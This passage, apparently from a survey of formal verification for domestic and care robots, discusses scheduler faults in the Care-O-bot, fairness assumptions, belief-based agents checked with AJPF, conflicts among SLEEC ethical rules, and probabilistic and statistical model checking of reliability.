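| Just after 30 seconds | The guard of the fridge alert (priority 60) becomes true, and the alert interrupts the trip | True |
| A little later | The robot drives to the living room and says that the fridge door is open | True |
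| Next | The alert cancels any pending trips to the charger, the table and the sofa | False |
| Finally | The robot offers two buttons, "go to kitchen" and "wait here" | False |

The scheduler can start the sofa trip only if the flag is true, so the robot never resumes it. The robot stands in the living room, and neither button sends it to the sofa. In the printed rules, the robot offers the sofa as a destination only when it is waiting in the kitchen, so the resident would have to send it back there and start again.

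This run violates the sofa property, which SPIN had confirmed for all four versions of the resident. NuSMV could not have found this violation, because none of the seven properties it checked concerns the sofa order.

The failure is a nuisance when the robot is going to the sofa. It could matter more when the robot is going to its charger, since the alert cancels that trip too. Under the printed rules, the robot goes to its charger only when the resident chooses this, and none of them refers to the battery. Unless a lower layer of the software prevents this, a robot whose charging trip is cancelled could stay in the living room until its battery runs out.

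The alert does not cancel a trip to the kitchen. If the resident had ordered one, its flag would still be true after the alert, and the robot could set off again. The designers may have intended this difference, since an open fridge is a good reason to go to the kitchen, and cancelling the other trips stops the robot from driving away while the resident decides what to do. But the robot does not tell the resident that it has cancelled an order, so the resident may still expect the robot to carry it out.

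Dixon warns that designers need to be careful when they reset flags around interruptible behaviours. The group found one wrongly set flag by reading the rules rather than by running the checker, but Dixon doesn't say which flag it was. Reading is evidently still a good way to find faults in 31 behaviours, though it would be much less dependable with several hundred.

### Does it help to assume that alarms stop?

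An obvious response to the kitchen property's failure is to assume that doorbells and fridge alarms eventually stop. This is a fairness assumption, like the one that excluded endless visitors from the kettle robot's model.

*Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) points out that no one can prove a meaningful liveness property without some assumption of this sort, because a program might otherwise just stop. The weakest such assumption is progress, which means that the system takes another step whenever it can. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) notes that people often make this assumption without acknowledging it. The Care-O-bot models include it, because the robot completes every action it starts.

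Fairness assumptions are stronger. Under weak fairness, a task that remains possible from some moment on eventually happens. Under strong fairness, a task eventually happens even if it is only possible intermittently, provided it keeps becoming possible again. *Justness* (2019) gives the example of Bart, a customer who wants a beer. Weak fairness is enough to prove that he gets one, but progress alone is not. The paper argues that fairness assumptions are unwarranted by default and can lead to false guarantees.

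Assuming weak fairness between the Care-O-bot's behaviours could produce a false guarantee. Once the resident has ordered a trip to the kitchen, the guard on that behaviour stays true until the robot has made the trip, so an engineer who assumed weak fairness could "prove" that the robot always gets there. But the assumption contradicts the robot's scheduling rules, which always run the higher-priority behaviour first, however long the kitchen trip has been waiting.

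It is more reasonable to make an assumption about the house. Let *alarm* be true whenever the guard of some higher-priority behaviour holds. The engineer then asks the checker to prove the kitchen property only for runs that satisfy the assumption. The exact wording matters:

- G F ¬*alarm* means that there is always another quiet moment. This is too weak. The robot may set off in each quiet moment and be back at the door in the next, for ever.
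- F G ¬*alarm* means that from some moment onwards there are no more alarms. The robot can then finish its trip, provided that no behaviour of equal priority gets in the way. But nobody's doorbell falls silent for ever.
- G F (¬*alarm* ∧ X ¬*alarm* ∧ … ), with one term for each step of the trip, means that there is always another quiet period long enough for the whole trip. This is believable in most houses and would also be enough.

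The third version depends on how long things take, which the models represent poorly. If the fridge stays open, the robot repeats its alert after five minutes. A real robot could probably reach the kitchen in that time. In Gainer's generated model, one state can stand for ten minutes, so the five-minute wait takes a single state while the trip takes several. The alert could then keep interrupting the trip forever, and the checker would report a failure caused more by the rounding of time than by the robot's behaviour.

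The sofa order can still fail under all three assumptions, because a single alarm cancels it. The robot won't go to the sofa even if someone then shuts the fridge and nobody ever rings the bell again. That run satisfies even F G ¬*alarm*, the most generous of the three assumptions. The kitchen trip fails only if something keeps delaying it, but the alert deletes the sofa order, so the engineer has to change the rules.

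Deleting the row that clears the flag would not be a complete repair. The robot would then be free to leave for the sofa as soon as the alert ended. If the resident had just pressed "wait here", the instruction to wait and the trip to the sofa would both have priority 40, and the random order in which the robot loads its rules would decide between them. It would be better to add a third button that resumes the interrupted trip. The requirement could then be that every sofa order eventually leads either to the sofa or to a different choice by the resident:

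G (*sofa order* → F (*at sofa* ∨ *resident chooses otherwise*))

This still assumes that the resident eventually presses one of the buttons, which someone asleep in a chair will not do.

### What "verified" means for these properties

A verification result means that every run the robot's rules and the environment model can produce together satisfies the property being checked. If an engineer reports the result without describing the environment model, it can easily become false. For example, in the first Brahms model, the robot goes to the kitchen when told if the resident makes one choice an hour and nobody rings the doorbell. An engineer who left out those conditions and said that the Care-O-bot always goes to the kitchen when told would be wrong.

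A proof that allows for unrealistic events still covers the realistic ones, so it makes sense to start by assuming that the sensors can report anything, then examine each counterexample and exclude an event only if there is good reason to think it can't happen in the house. The exclusions are part of the result, because a proof that holds for someone who lives alone and has no doorbell may not hold for a family of five.

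Someone must also check the environment model against real life. Webster and colleagues said in their first study that trust in the results depends on showing that the models of both the robot and its surroundings are accurate. A few days of one person's activities are a start, but they do not show what an ill resident, a child or a dog might do.

The two studies checked eleven properties between them, four in Brahms and seven in NuSMV. None would directly prevent an injury. The medicine property comes closest, but it covers only the robot's record, not the spoken reminder. The tray property establishes that the tray goes up when it should, but does not cover what is on it.

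Eight of the eleven properties, including the medicine property, concern reliability. They are about whether the robot goes where the resident sends it, reports an open fridge, offers company or keeps track of the time. The results don't show how often the robot would fail. A proof rules out bad scheduler decisions as a cause of missed orders, within the limits of the model. A failed check shows that the robot can miss an order, but not whether this would happen every day or once in the robot's lifetime.

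The other three, the ones NuSMV proved, describe how the scheduler works rather than safety or reliability as a resident would recognise them. Under one of them, for example, a fridge alert stops a trip to the kitchen, which means the robot drops what the resident asked for. Whether that is desirable depends on which job matters more at the time.

Neither study reports checking the physical safety property in Dixon's slides, that the robot never lowers its tray while something is on it.

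## Robots that reason with beliefs, goals and social rules

The Care-O-bot's rules specify what the robot does but not why. After the fridge alert deletes an order to go to the sofa, the database has no record that the resident still wants the robot there. An agent that stores its beliefs and goals can keep such a record, and an engineer can check the robot's decisions against it.

### From a belief to an action

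Many of these agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people reason about what to do. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) divides an agent's goals into desires, which are long-term, and intentions, which the agent is actively pursuing. The agent's beliefs are just entries in a list that the program consults, and they may be incomplete or wrong.

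Suppose a home robot finds the resident lying on the living-room floor. A simple agent might respond like this:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perception | Camera software recognises a person lying down |
| Belief | The agent adds *on floor* to its beliefs |
| Goal | The new belief triggers a plan that adds the goal *help* |
| Plan | The agent looks for a plan for this goal whose guard holds, and finds one that starts with a question |
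| Intention | The chosen plan becomes an intention, a sequence of steps to carry out |
| Action | The robot asks, "Are you okay?" |

The cycle then starts again. If the resident says nothing for half a minute, the agent adds the belief *silent*, and the guard of a second plan now holds. In Gwendolen, the programming language that Dennis and colleagues use, that plan could look like this:

+!help : {B silent} ← phone(carer)

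The part before the colon is the trigger, here the goal of getting help. The braces contain the guard, and the arrow points to the steps. The guard needs careful wording because a guard such as "the agent does not believe that the resident has answered" would be true from the start, and the robot might phone before asking anything.

A Care-O-bot behaviour also has a guard and a list of actions, but no goal that outlasts them. A Gwendolen agent keeps trying the plans that apply to such a goal until it believes it has achieved it. If the sofa order had been a goal of this kind, finishing the fridge alert would not have ended it. A programmer could still have written a step that drops the goal, but an engineer could then use the checker to find out whether the agent ever drops an order it hasn't carried out.

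### A small agent above the controllers

Dennis and colleagues keep the agent separate from the programs that control wheels, arms or engines. The main alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single model in which every state has its own equations for quantities such as speed. Such models are poorly suited to complicated decisions. Checkers often have to treat the whole model as one unit, so engineers can reuse little of the work after a change. Automatic checking is also possible only for restricted kinds of equations. Users and accident investigators may want to know the reason for a decision, which is hard to extract from a hybrid automaton.

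An "abstraction engine" connects the two parts by turning measurements into statements. In one of the group's satellite examples, the controllers work with a fuel pressure of 65.3, while the agent reasons about whether a thruster is broken. In a home, the camera software would work with outlines and distances, and the agent would receive only the statement *on floor*. The rule that distinguishes a fallen person from someone looking under the sofa is therefore outside the agent, so a proof about the agent does not cover it.

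The agent is then small enough to check exhaustively. The group's checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine (the software that executes Java programs) that can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different continuation. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) notes that AJPF explores executions of the actual program, whereas ordinary model checking explores a separate model. An engineer therefore doesn't have to translate the robot's rules into a model and risk misreading a phrase such as "within the last 10 seconds".

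AJPF still needs a stand-in for the house. Dennis and colleagues supply every relevant sensor report at random, so the checker follows all combinations, much as NuSMV did when the doorbell could ring at any moment. Checking a program this way is usually much slower than checking a model, but *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it happens before the robot goes into use and so does not slow the robot down.

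*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives the agent a contract, a list of guarantees about its behaviour, and uses AJPF to check that the agent's program meets them. The robot's other modules need their own checks.

### Safe choices and mistaken beliefs

The obvious safety property is G ¬*bad*, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Nobody can prove this about a real house with stairs, pets and visitors. Dennis and colleagues argue that the most important thing to prove is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. AJPF's property language adds operators for this purpose. B *p* means that the agent believes *p*, and I *p* means that the agent has the goal *p* and has selected a plan for it. For any outcome *a* that the robot could bring about, the property is:

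G ¬(I *a* ∧ B *unsafe*(*a*))

In words, the robot never intends anything it believes to be unsafe.

Dennis and colleagues also give a more general formula, G B ¬*bad*, and explain it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The formula is stricter than the explanation. It requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening, whereas an agent with no information at all would satisfy the explanation. The difference matters for the robot's tray:

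- G ¬(I *tray lowered* ∧ B *tray loaded*) allows a robot that has never checked its tray to lower it.
- G (I *tray lowered* → B *tray empty*) requires the robot to believe that the tray is empty first.

With hot tea about, the second property is clearly the one to prove. Suppose AJPF proves it. Whatever the sensors report, the robot then intends to lower the tray only when it believes the tray is empty. There may still be a cup on it. To get from the belief to the fact, the engineer needs an assumption about the sensor:

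G (B *tray empty* → *tray empty*)

Together, the two formulas imply G (I *tray lowered* → *tray empty*), which is much closer to what the resident cares about. It is still not quite enough, because someone could put a cup on the tray after the robot forms the intention. The robot would have to check again just before the tray moves.

Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this kind of reasoning with a robot that searches a grid of nine squares for a person after an earthquake. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This doesn't guarantee that the robot finds the person, so they added three assumptions: the robot believes it sees the person exactly when the two are in the same square, it is always right about its own position, and the person does not move. They then used a theorem prover to derive that the robot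 eventually finds the person. The proof fails without the third assumption because the robot and a moving person could keep missing each other, as could a home robot and a resident walking around the house.

In the Care-O-bot studies, Webster and colleagues assumed that every sensor is accurate, so the robot's beliefs always match the facts. If a heavy shopping bag on the sofa registered as a person while the television was on, the robot could come over and offer to watch television even though nobody was sitting there. The proof about the television offer would still be valid, because it covers only houses where sensors never make such errors.

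The assumption is also stronger than safety requires. A robot that wrongly believes the tray is empty may spill tea on somebody, but if it wrongly believes the tray is loaded, it just won't lower the tray, which is a failure of reliability, not safety. An engineer who can't get a perfect sensor can choose one that errs towards "loaded".

Some checks can find faults in a robot's beliefs. *Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016) considers a household robot that sees something rolling across a table, which may be a glass or only an effect of the light. If its observations conflict, the robot can consult more accurate sensors. The analysis shows whether the robot's reasoning reaches a decision or could loop indefinitely, but it can't show whether there is a glass, which takes measurements of the sensors. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot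 Teams* (2016), the formal model of a robot handing over objects used placeholder figures for sensor reliability, and its results disagreed with experiments. Substituting measured failure rates did not fix this, because the model applied them to every sensor reading instead of to each handover as a whole, which made its results less accurate.

Separating a robot's choices from its beliefs is useful after an accident too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. The first car needs better information, while the second may need different rules or no change at all.

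### From "do no harm" to a formula

The eleven properties checked for the Care-O-bot would not directly prevent an injury, which raises the question of how engineers should choose properties. In *Towards Deriving Verification Properties*, Winikoff (2019) works through a scenario with the same robot and remarks that an open fridge matters much less than a reminder to take medicine. His method for deriving properties resembles a hazard analysis, in which safety engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone and trace each one to its causes.

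Winikoff starts with a general principle, "do no harm", and asks how the robot could violate it in this particular home. The resident could come to harm by not staying healthy or by being at risk. She might not stay healthy if she had too little food, too little drink or the wrong medicine. Too little food means fewer than three meals a day, and the robot could contribute to that by failing to remind her. Reversing this last step gives a property that a checker can test:

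G (*time for lunch* → (*eating* ∨ X *remind*))

If the resident is not already eating at lunchtime, the robot must remind her next. In other branches, the robot must alert someone in an emergency, and must follow the resident or inform someone if she leaves the house.

At every step, the analyst also asks whether the list is complete. Winikoff suggests that enough food, enough drink and the right medicine would not guarantee good health, because people also need exercise and company. No program can determine whether the list is complete, so the result depends on who takes part in the analysis. For example, the person's doctor and daughter would probably add different branches.

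The derivation also assumes that a resident eats when the robot reminds her, which Winikoff admits is too strong. A proof of the lunch property therefore guarantees only that the robot will remind her to eat.

Winikoff's property for drinks is sensible in intent but makes no exception for sleep. If the resident has not had a drink for more than two hours, the robot must remind her every 15 minutes until she has one. A resident who drank a glass of water at 11 p.m. would get her first reminder at about 1 a.m. and another every 15 minutes until she had a drink. Winikoff presents the method as an early sketch and says that some of the formulas could be more precise, but a checker would have accepted this one and confirmed that the robot obeyed it.

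Fisher and colleagues warn that engineers tend to leave out requirements that are obvious to a human operator. They propose deriving a robot's requirements from the tests that people must pass before they may do a job, and adding what those tests take for granted.

### Opening the curtains

Researchers have developed a format for such requirements, SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse one that Townsend and colleagues had written for a nursing home. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. In logic, this becomes three statements:

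- (*asked* ∧ *dressed*) → *open*
- (*asked* ∧ ¬*dressed* ∧ ¬*distressed*) → (*keep closed* ∧ *explain*)
- (*asked* ∧ ¬*dressed* ∧ *distressed*) → *open*

Exactly one of them applies whenever the user asks, so the robot always has an instruction and never has two.

"A unless B" means that A holds if B is false, but it leaves open whether A holds if B is true. In Troquard and colleagues' example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", Ana might still join remotely from Rome. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot from opening them when the user is undressed. The prohibition comes from a further clause beginning "in which case", and a rule without that clause does not protect the user's privacy.

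Rules with chained exceptions are also hard to formalise. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises earlier formalisations for treating "unless" as an ordinary "or", because "*p* or *q* or *r*" is not equivalent to "*p* or *q*, and *p* or *r*". Suppose a robot must act (*p*) unless *q* unless *r*, and only *q* is true. The first formula allows the robot to do nothing, but the second requires it to act.

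De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises, in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. One rule covers a patient who stops exercising. The robot normally waits a minute and shows the next exercise, but if the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement. If it has already done that, it asks the patient what to do, and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. To avoid needless interruptions, De Sanctis and colleagues intend the last exception to apply only after the robot has tried encouragement, so a patient who stops because of a sore knee may first be encouraged to continue.

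They acknowledge that the robot's main program, not these rules, should handle severe problems. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes another SLEEC language, in which the last exception that holds takes precedence over any earlier ones. In that language, the same English sentence would mean that the robot sends for the nurse at once. As with behaviour trees, engineers need to know which definition their tool uses.

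SLEEC rules also depend on beliefs. To apply the curtains rule, a robot needs to know whether the user is dressed and how distressed she is. It would probably use a camera to find out, which could see her undressed even though the rule is meant to protect her privacy at the window. In tests by De Sanctis and colleagues, their system selected the correct duty in all 750 cases, but they simulated what the robot perceived. This is good evidence that the system applies the rules correctly, but it does not show whether a robot could recognise a patient in pain.

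### When two rules conflict

Calinescu and colleagues use a home-care robot called ALMI, which helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its draft rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

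Each is reasonable alone. The second respects a person who has slipped, feels fine and doesn't want an ambulance. But they can conflict:

| Minute | Event | Fall rule | Smoke rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot finds the resident on the floor and she refuses help | No call before minute 4 | Does not apply |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | No call before minute 4 | Call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline arrives | A call is still forbidden | A call is overdue |

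To find conflicts between two rules automatically, a program translates each rule into a precise description of the timelines it allows, with time advancing in steps called "tocks". A model checker then searches for a sequence of events after which the rules can't both be satisfied, and returns any it finds as a counterexample.

Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict by shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This works no matter when the alarm sounds, because the smoke rule allows two minutes and the ban can use up only one of them. However, the resident's refusal then protects her for only a minute, even when there is no fire. It would be better to keep the longer ban and add an exception for smoke. Their proposed run-time safeguard gives the smoke alarm priority in this way.

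A second tool, which checks all the rules together, found a more dangerous fault. The fall rule forbids the robot to phone for help unless the person agrees, so it can't call for someone who is unconscious, when help is needed most. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a way to check whether the person is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether there is an answer.

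This tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, looks for five kinds of fault: rules that can never apply without breaking another rule, rules that conflict only in certain situations, redundant rules, sets of rules that prevent something the robot ought to do, and sets that permit something it ought not to do. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, a philosopher and two engineers, to write rules for systems of this sort. The tool identified 40 faults in their 233 rules, or about one for every six rules.

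A counterexample may be a list of events, sensor values and tocks, which a lawyer would find hard to interpret. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to explain the counterexamples and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to remove four faults. Both groups removed all four with the language model and only two without it. Each group used the language model first, so tiredness may account for some of the difference. The score also measures only whether the rules became consistent, so deleting the smoke rule to remove the conflict in the table would pass the check.

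Conflicts can also arise between the rules and the robot's ordinary tasks. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) start with a value such as autonomy, represent it with something concrete, such as consent, and automatically translate the resulting goals into SLEEC rules. In their example, sensors monitor a patient's health. Checking the rules showed that if the patient withdraws consent to full monitoring while the system is tracking her outdoors, one rule requires tracking to continue and another forbids it, so the system gets stuck. The researchers suggest that people may negotiate over values such as privacy and autonomy, while safety requirements stay fixed.

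Once the rules are consistent, a checker can test the robot's design against them. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, ALMI is fetching ingredients when someone falls, and its designers have let it finish its current task before responding to emergencies. The checker finds a counterexample in which ALMI takes five minutes to call for help, one minute longer than the rule allows. The Care-O-bot's fridge alert can delay its response to the doorbell in the same way, but ALMI's delay is more serious because it would leave someone lying on the floor.

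### Is choosing the property the hard part?

Critics can reasonably say that these methods leave the hardest step, choosing which properties to verify, to people. Winikoff opens by quoting the view that this choice is a problem for every kind of formal analysis, and Fisher and colleagues ask how anyone can verify a system without knowing what to expect of it. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. A robot could satisfy every property people chose and still behave terribly in a situation nobody thought of.

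The objection is correct, but it applies equally to testing, since a tester also has to decide what counts as a pass. An advantage of formal rules is that a program can search them for omissions. LEGOS-SLEEC found that the fall rule would leave a resident without help if she was unconscious and refused consent, and nobody had to think of that case beforehand. Someone did have to specify that the robot must be able to call for help when a person is unresponsive, so the tool can find gaps only in relation to purposes and dangers that people have already listed.

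People may also disagree about values but still agree on a rule. De Sanctis and colleagues asked four experts about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One thought the rule reflected a legal requirement, while two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. This disagreement affected the rule's label but not the robot's behaviour. Disagreement over how long a robot should respect a fallen person's refusal of help is harder to settle, because any answer changes what happens to that person. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the robot a valid outcome if the people involved can't agree on such requirements.

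Fisher and colleagues propose a separate layer of ranked principles above the rules, to guide the robot when no rule applies. A robot that ranked danger to life above privacy, and privacy above convenience, could call for help in a fire even if the resident had just refused help and no rule covered that case. An engineer could check that the robot follows this order, but someone would still have to choose it, and the resident might well want a say.

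## Estimating how often a robot will fail

The requirement that the Care-O-bot always carry out its kitchen order failed a check with NuSMV because the doorbell might keep ringing forever. A resident would rather know how often the robot fails to turn up. Almost any job in a home can fail occasionally, so requiring the robot to succeed every time is too strict for most jobs. It is more useful to require a minimum probability that the robot finishes the job within a given time. Checking this requires a model that contains probabilities.

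### Adding probabilities to the model

The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain. It has states and labels like the kettle robot's model, but every transition has a probability, and the probabilities of the transitions leaving a state add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state, so if it matters how many reminders the robot has already given, the model needs a separate state for each number.

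A Markov decision process also includes choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one square it can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. No probability is assigned to the choice of direction itself. A strategy is a rule for making such choices, and once an engineer fixes one, the robot's behaviour in the model depends only on chance.

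PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, can test properties such as:

P≥0.8 [F≤10 *goal*]

In words, the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8. In a model with choices, this must hold under every strategy. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) uses a similar property with no time limit, P≥0.9 [F *success*]. PRISM can also calculate the highest probability of success, which the robot could achieve by choosing perfectly, or the lowest, which is guaranteed however badly it chooses.

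Probabilities also quantify the difference between the Care-O-bot's kitchen and sofa orders. Suppose an alarm interrupts one trip in ten, independently of earlier trips. The robot resumes an interrupted trip to the kitchen, and the chance that alarms interrupt its first *n* attempts is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The robot therefore reaches the kitchen eventually with probability 1, even though the model contains a run in which it never does. But a fridge alert deletes a sofa order, so if one sofa trip in ten meets an alert, 10% of the orders fail, however long the resident waits.

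### Three reminders

Suppose a robot reminds the resident to take a tablet up to three times, and she hears each reminder with probability 0.9. There is also a 2% chance that she is asleep throughout.

| State | What may happen next |
|---|---|
| Start | She is awake (0.98, go to First) or asleep throughout (0.02, go to Missed) |
| First | She hears the reminder (0.9, go to Heard) or doesn't (0.1, go to Second) |
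| Second | She hears it (0.9, go to Heard) or doesn't (0.1, go to Third) |
| Third | She hears it (0.9, go to Heard) or doesn't (0.1, go to Missed) |
| Heard, Missed | Nothing changes |

The engineer wants her to hear a reminder at least 99% of the time:

P≥0.99 [F≤4 *heard*]

The limit is four steps because the model uses one to settle whether she is asleep and up to three for the reminders.

A model that leaves out sleep treats the three attempts as independent. The chance that the person misses all of them is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so she hears at least one with probability 0.999 and the property holds. Including sleep lowers this probability to 0.98 × 0.999, or about 0.979, and the property fails. If the robot does this once a day, the first model predicts about one missed tablet every three years, and the second predicts nearly eight a year.

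Adding more reminders could not raise the probability above 0.98, because someone who sleeps through three will sleep through the rest. To exceed that limit, the robot would have to do something different, such as phoning a relative.

The first model wrongly assumed that the resident hears or misses each reminder independently of the others, and a more accurate hearing rate would not have revealed this mistake. If she leaves her hearing aid out one day in ten, and hears no reminders on those days but all of them on the others, a log will still show that she hears 90% of reminders. Repeating them would not help, and she would miss her tablet one day in ten. If instead she never missed all three reminders on the same day, she would never miss her tablet. A 90% hearing rate is therefore compatible with any probability from 0.9 to 1 that she takes her tablet on a given day. Narrowing this range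 requires a log that records which reminders she missed on the same day.

### Serving a person quickly, slowly and on one battery

Some requirements conflict, and an engineer may have to settle for meeting each one partly. Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues studied this problem with a simulated home robot in *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (2016), work done partly under the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project. The robot shares a seven-by-seven grid with a person who has memory loss and is modelled as moving at random. It must reach and serve the person, avoid collisions, and return to a charging station in one corner when its battery runs low.

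Ideally, the robot would move slowly for safety but still serve the person quickly. Morse and colleagues combined six speed limits with ten time limits into 60 specifications, ordered from the strictest (speed 1, one time cycle) to the most relaxed (speed 6, ten cycles). They used PRISM to calculate the probability that the robot would serve the person under each specification, for nine levels of starting charge from 1 to 25 units. Each check took less than a minute on a laptop-class processor.

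The strictest specification was impossible at every level of charge. With more than 5 units, Morse and colleagues identified three workable compromises:

- a speed limit of 4 and a time limit of 4 cycles
- a speed limit of 3 and a time limit of 5 cycles
- a speed limit of 2 and a time limit of 6 cycles

They preferred the slowest option because a slower robot is safer. But when the battery starts with about 4 units, they list only the two faster options as acceptable. This is probably because the model deducts one unit for each cycle the robot moves, whatever its speed, so a slow journey uses more charge than a fast one over the same distance. A designer should check whether the real motors also use more charge on slow journeys before giving up the safer speed.

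The probabilities are also optimistic. PRISM reports the result for the worst starting state, but it assumes that the robot chooses the best possible action at every step. Morse and colleagues' claim that the system achieves the reported figure regardless of circumstance is therefore true only of a robot that chooses this well. A robot with fixed rules like the Care-O-bot's might do much worse. The calculation is better suited to rejecting designs, because if even the best choices give a low probability, the designer needs a faster robot or a bigger battery.

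The study also does not show that the robot avoids collisions. Morse and colleagues assumed this by removing from the model any action that would immediately cause one. They acknowledge that the results are only as accurate as the model of the surroundings, and that choosing its probabilities takes evidence or expert knowledge. Modelling the person's movement as random is an obvious weakness, because someone with memory loss may still spend most of the day between a chair, the kitchen and the bathroom, and a robot could learn to wait nearby.

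### How many simulations are enough?

PRISM can examine every state of a small grid, but a person's tiredness changes continuously and differs from one person to the next. Statistical model checking avoids exhaustive search by simulating the model many times, with new random choices each time, and counting the runs that satisfy the property.

The result is an estimate with a margin of error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, give a standard bound on the number of runs, *k*:

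k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. Dividing this by 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002, gives about 18,400 runs.

| Largest error | Runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | about 18,400 |
| 0.001 | about 1.8 million |
| 0.0001 | about 184 million |

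The number of states does not appear in the formula, which is the method's main advantage over an exhaustive search, but each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many runs. This matters most for injuries, which ought to be very rare. If a robot tips its tray over somebody once in 10,000 trips, an estimate accurate to 0.01 cannot distinguish that robot from one that never does it. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which needs fewer runs for the same guarantee, but rare events still take many runs to estimate.

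They also found that many tools calculate the margin with methods that are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. One such method is the textbook formula, which estimates the margin from the mix of successes and failures in the sample. If 50 runs out of 50 succeed, there is no mix, so the formula gives a success rate of 100% with no margin, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends from about 93% to 100%. An engineer who used the textbook formula could thus report perfect reliability for a robot that fails one time in fifteen.

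### Simulating a tired patient

Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied the method to a robot that leads a patient along a hospital corridor. Their model, written for the checker UPPAAL, includes the patient's fatigue *F*, which runs from 0 (fully rested) to 1 (exhausted). It follows one curve while the patient walks and another while she recovers from exhaustion:

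- walking: F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)
- resting: F(t) = e^(−μt)

The time *t* is in seconds, and λ and μ set how fast the patient tires and recovers. Lestingi and colleagues set both to 0.005. A rested patient then reaches a fatigue of 0.26 after one minute of walking, 0.78 after five and 0.99 after fifteen. The curve never reaches 1, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off for exhaustion.

The probability that the patient passes out while the robot is moving was negligible in the first 5 minutes and above 90% after 2 hours. In one simulated run, the patient collapsed after walking for about 16 minutes without a break.

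These figures come from a model of a badly designed robot that starts and stops at random, regardless of how tired the patient is. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that the robot should monitor the patient's fatigue and respond to it, for example by stopping when the patient falls behind. The same change would suit a robot that accompanies an old person around the house. The proofs about the Care-O-bot's decision layer could not have revealed this problem, because a robot can follow its rules perfectly even when the person behind it collapses from fatigue.

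The values for fatigue deserve some scepticism too. *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2021), a later paper, sets the cut-off at 0.99 and gives different groups different rates. With these rates, a young, healthy person can walk for about two and a half hours before exhaustion, a young, sick one for less than 8 minutes, and an elderly, healthy one for less than 10. Many healthy 75-year-olds walk for much longer. A design based on this profile would make them rest unnecessarily, and some might stop using the robot.

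### When people do something the model leaves out

The 2021 study also compared predictions with what happened when a person took part. The robot had to lead one person to an item, then follow a doctor and carry some tools. UPPAAL simulated the job 389 times and estimated the probability of finishing within 70 seconds at between 0.902 and 1. In about 100 trials in a more realistic 3D simulator, where a human user controlled the simulated people, the robot finished in time in 96.1% of them.

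This agreement is encouraging, but the users in these trials behaved much as they were modelled to. In the next trial, the doctor was made to wait about 270 seconds before setting off. The robot had started with only 30% of its charge, enough for about 350 seconds, and its battery ran out before it finished the job. In another trial, someone in poor health wandered off the planned route and walked until exhausted. The model allowed people to disobey an instruction or choose when to start and stop, but not to leave the route, so its estimate could not include this failure.

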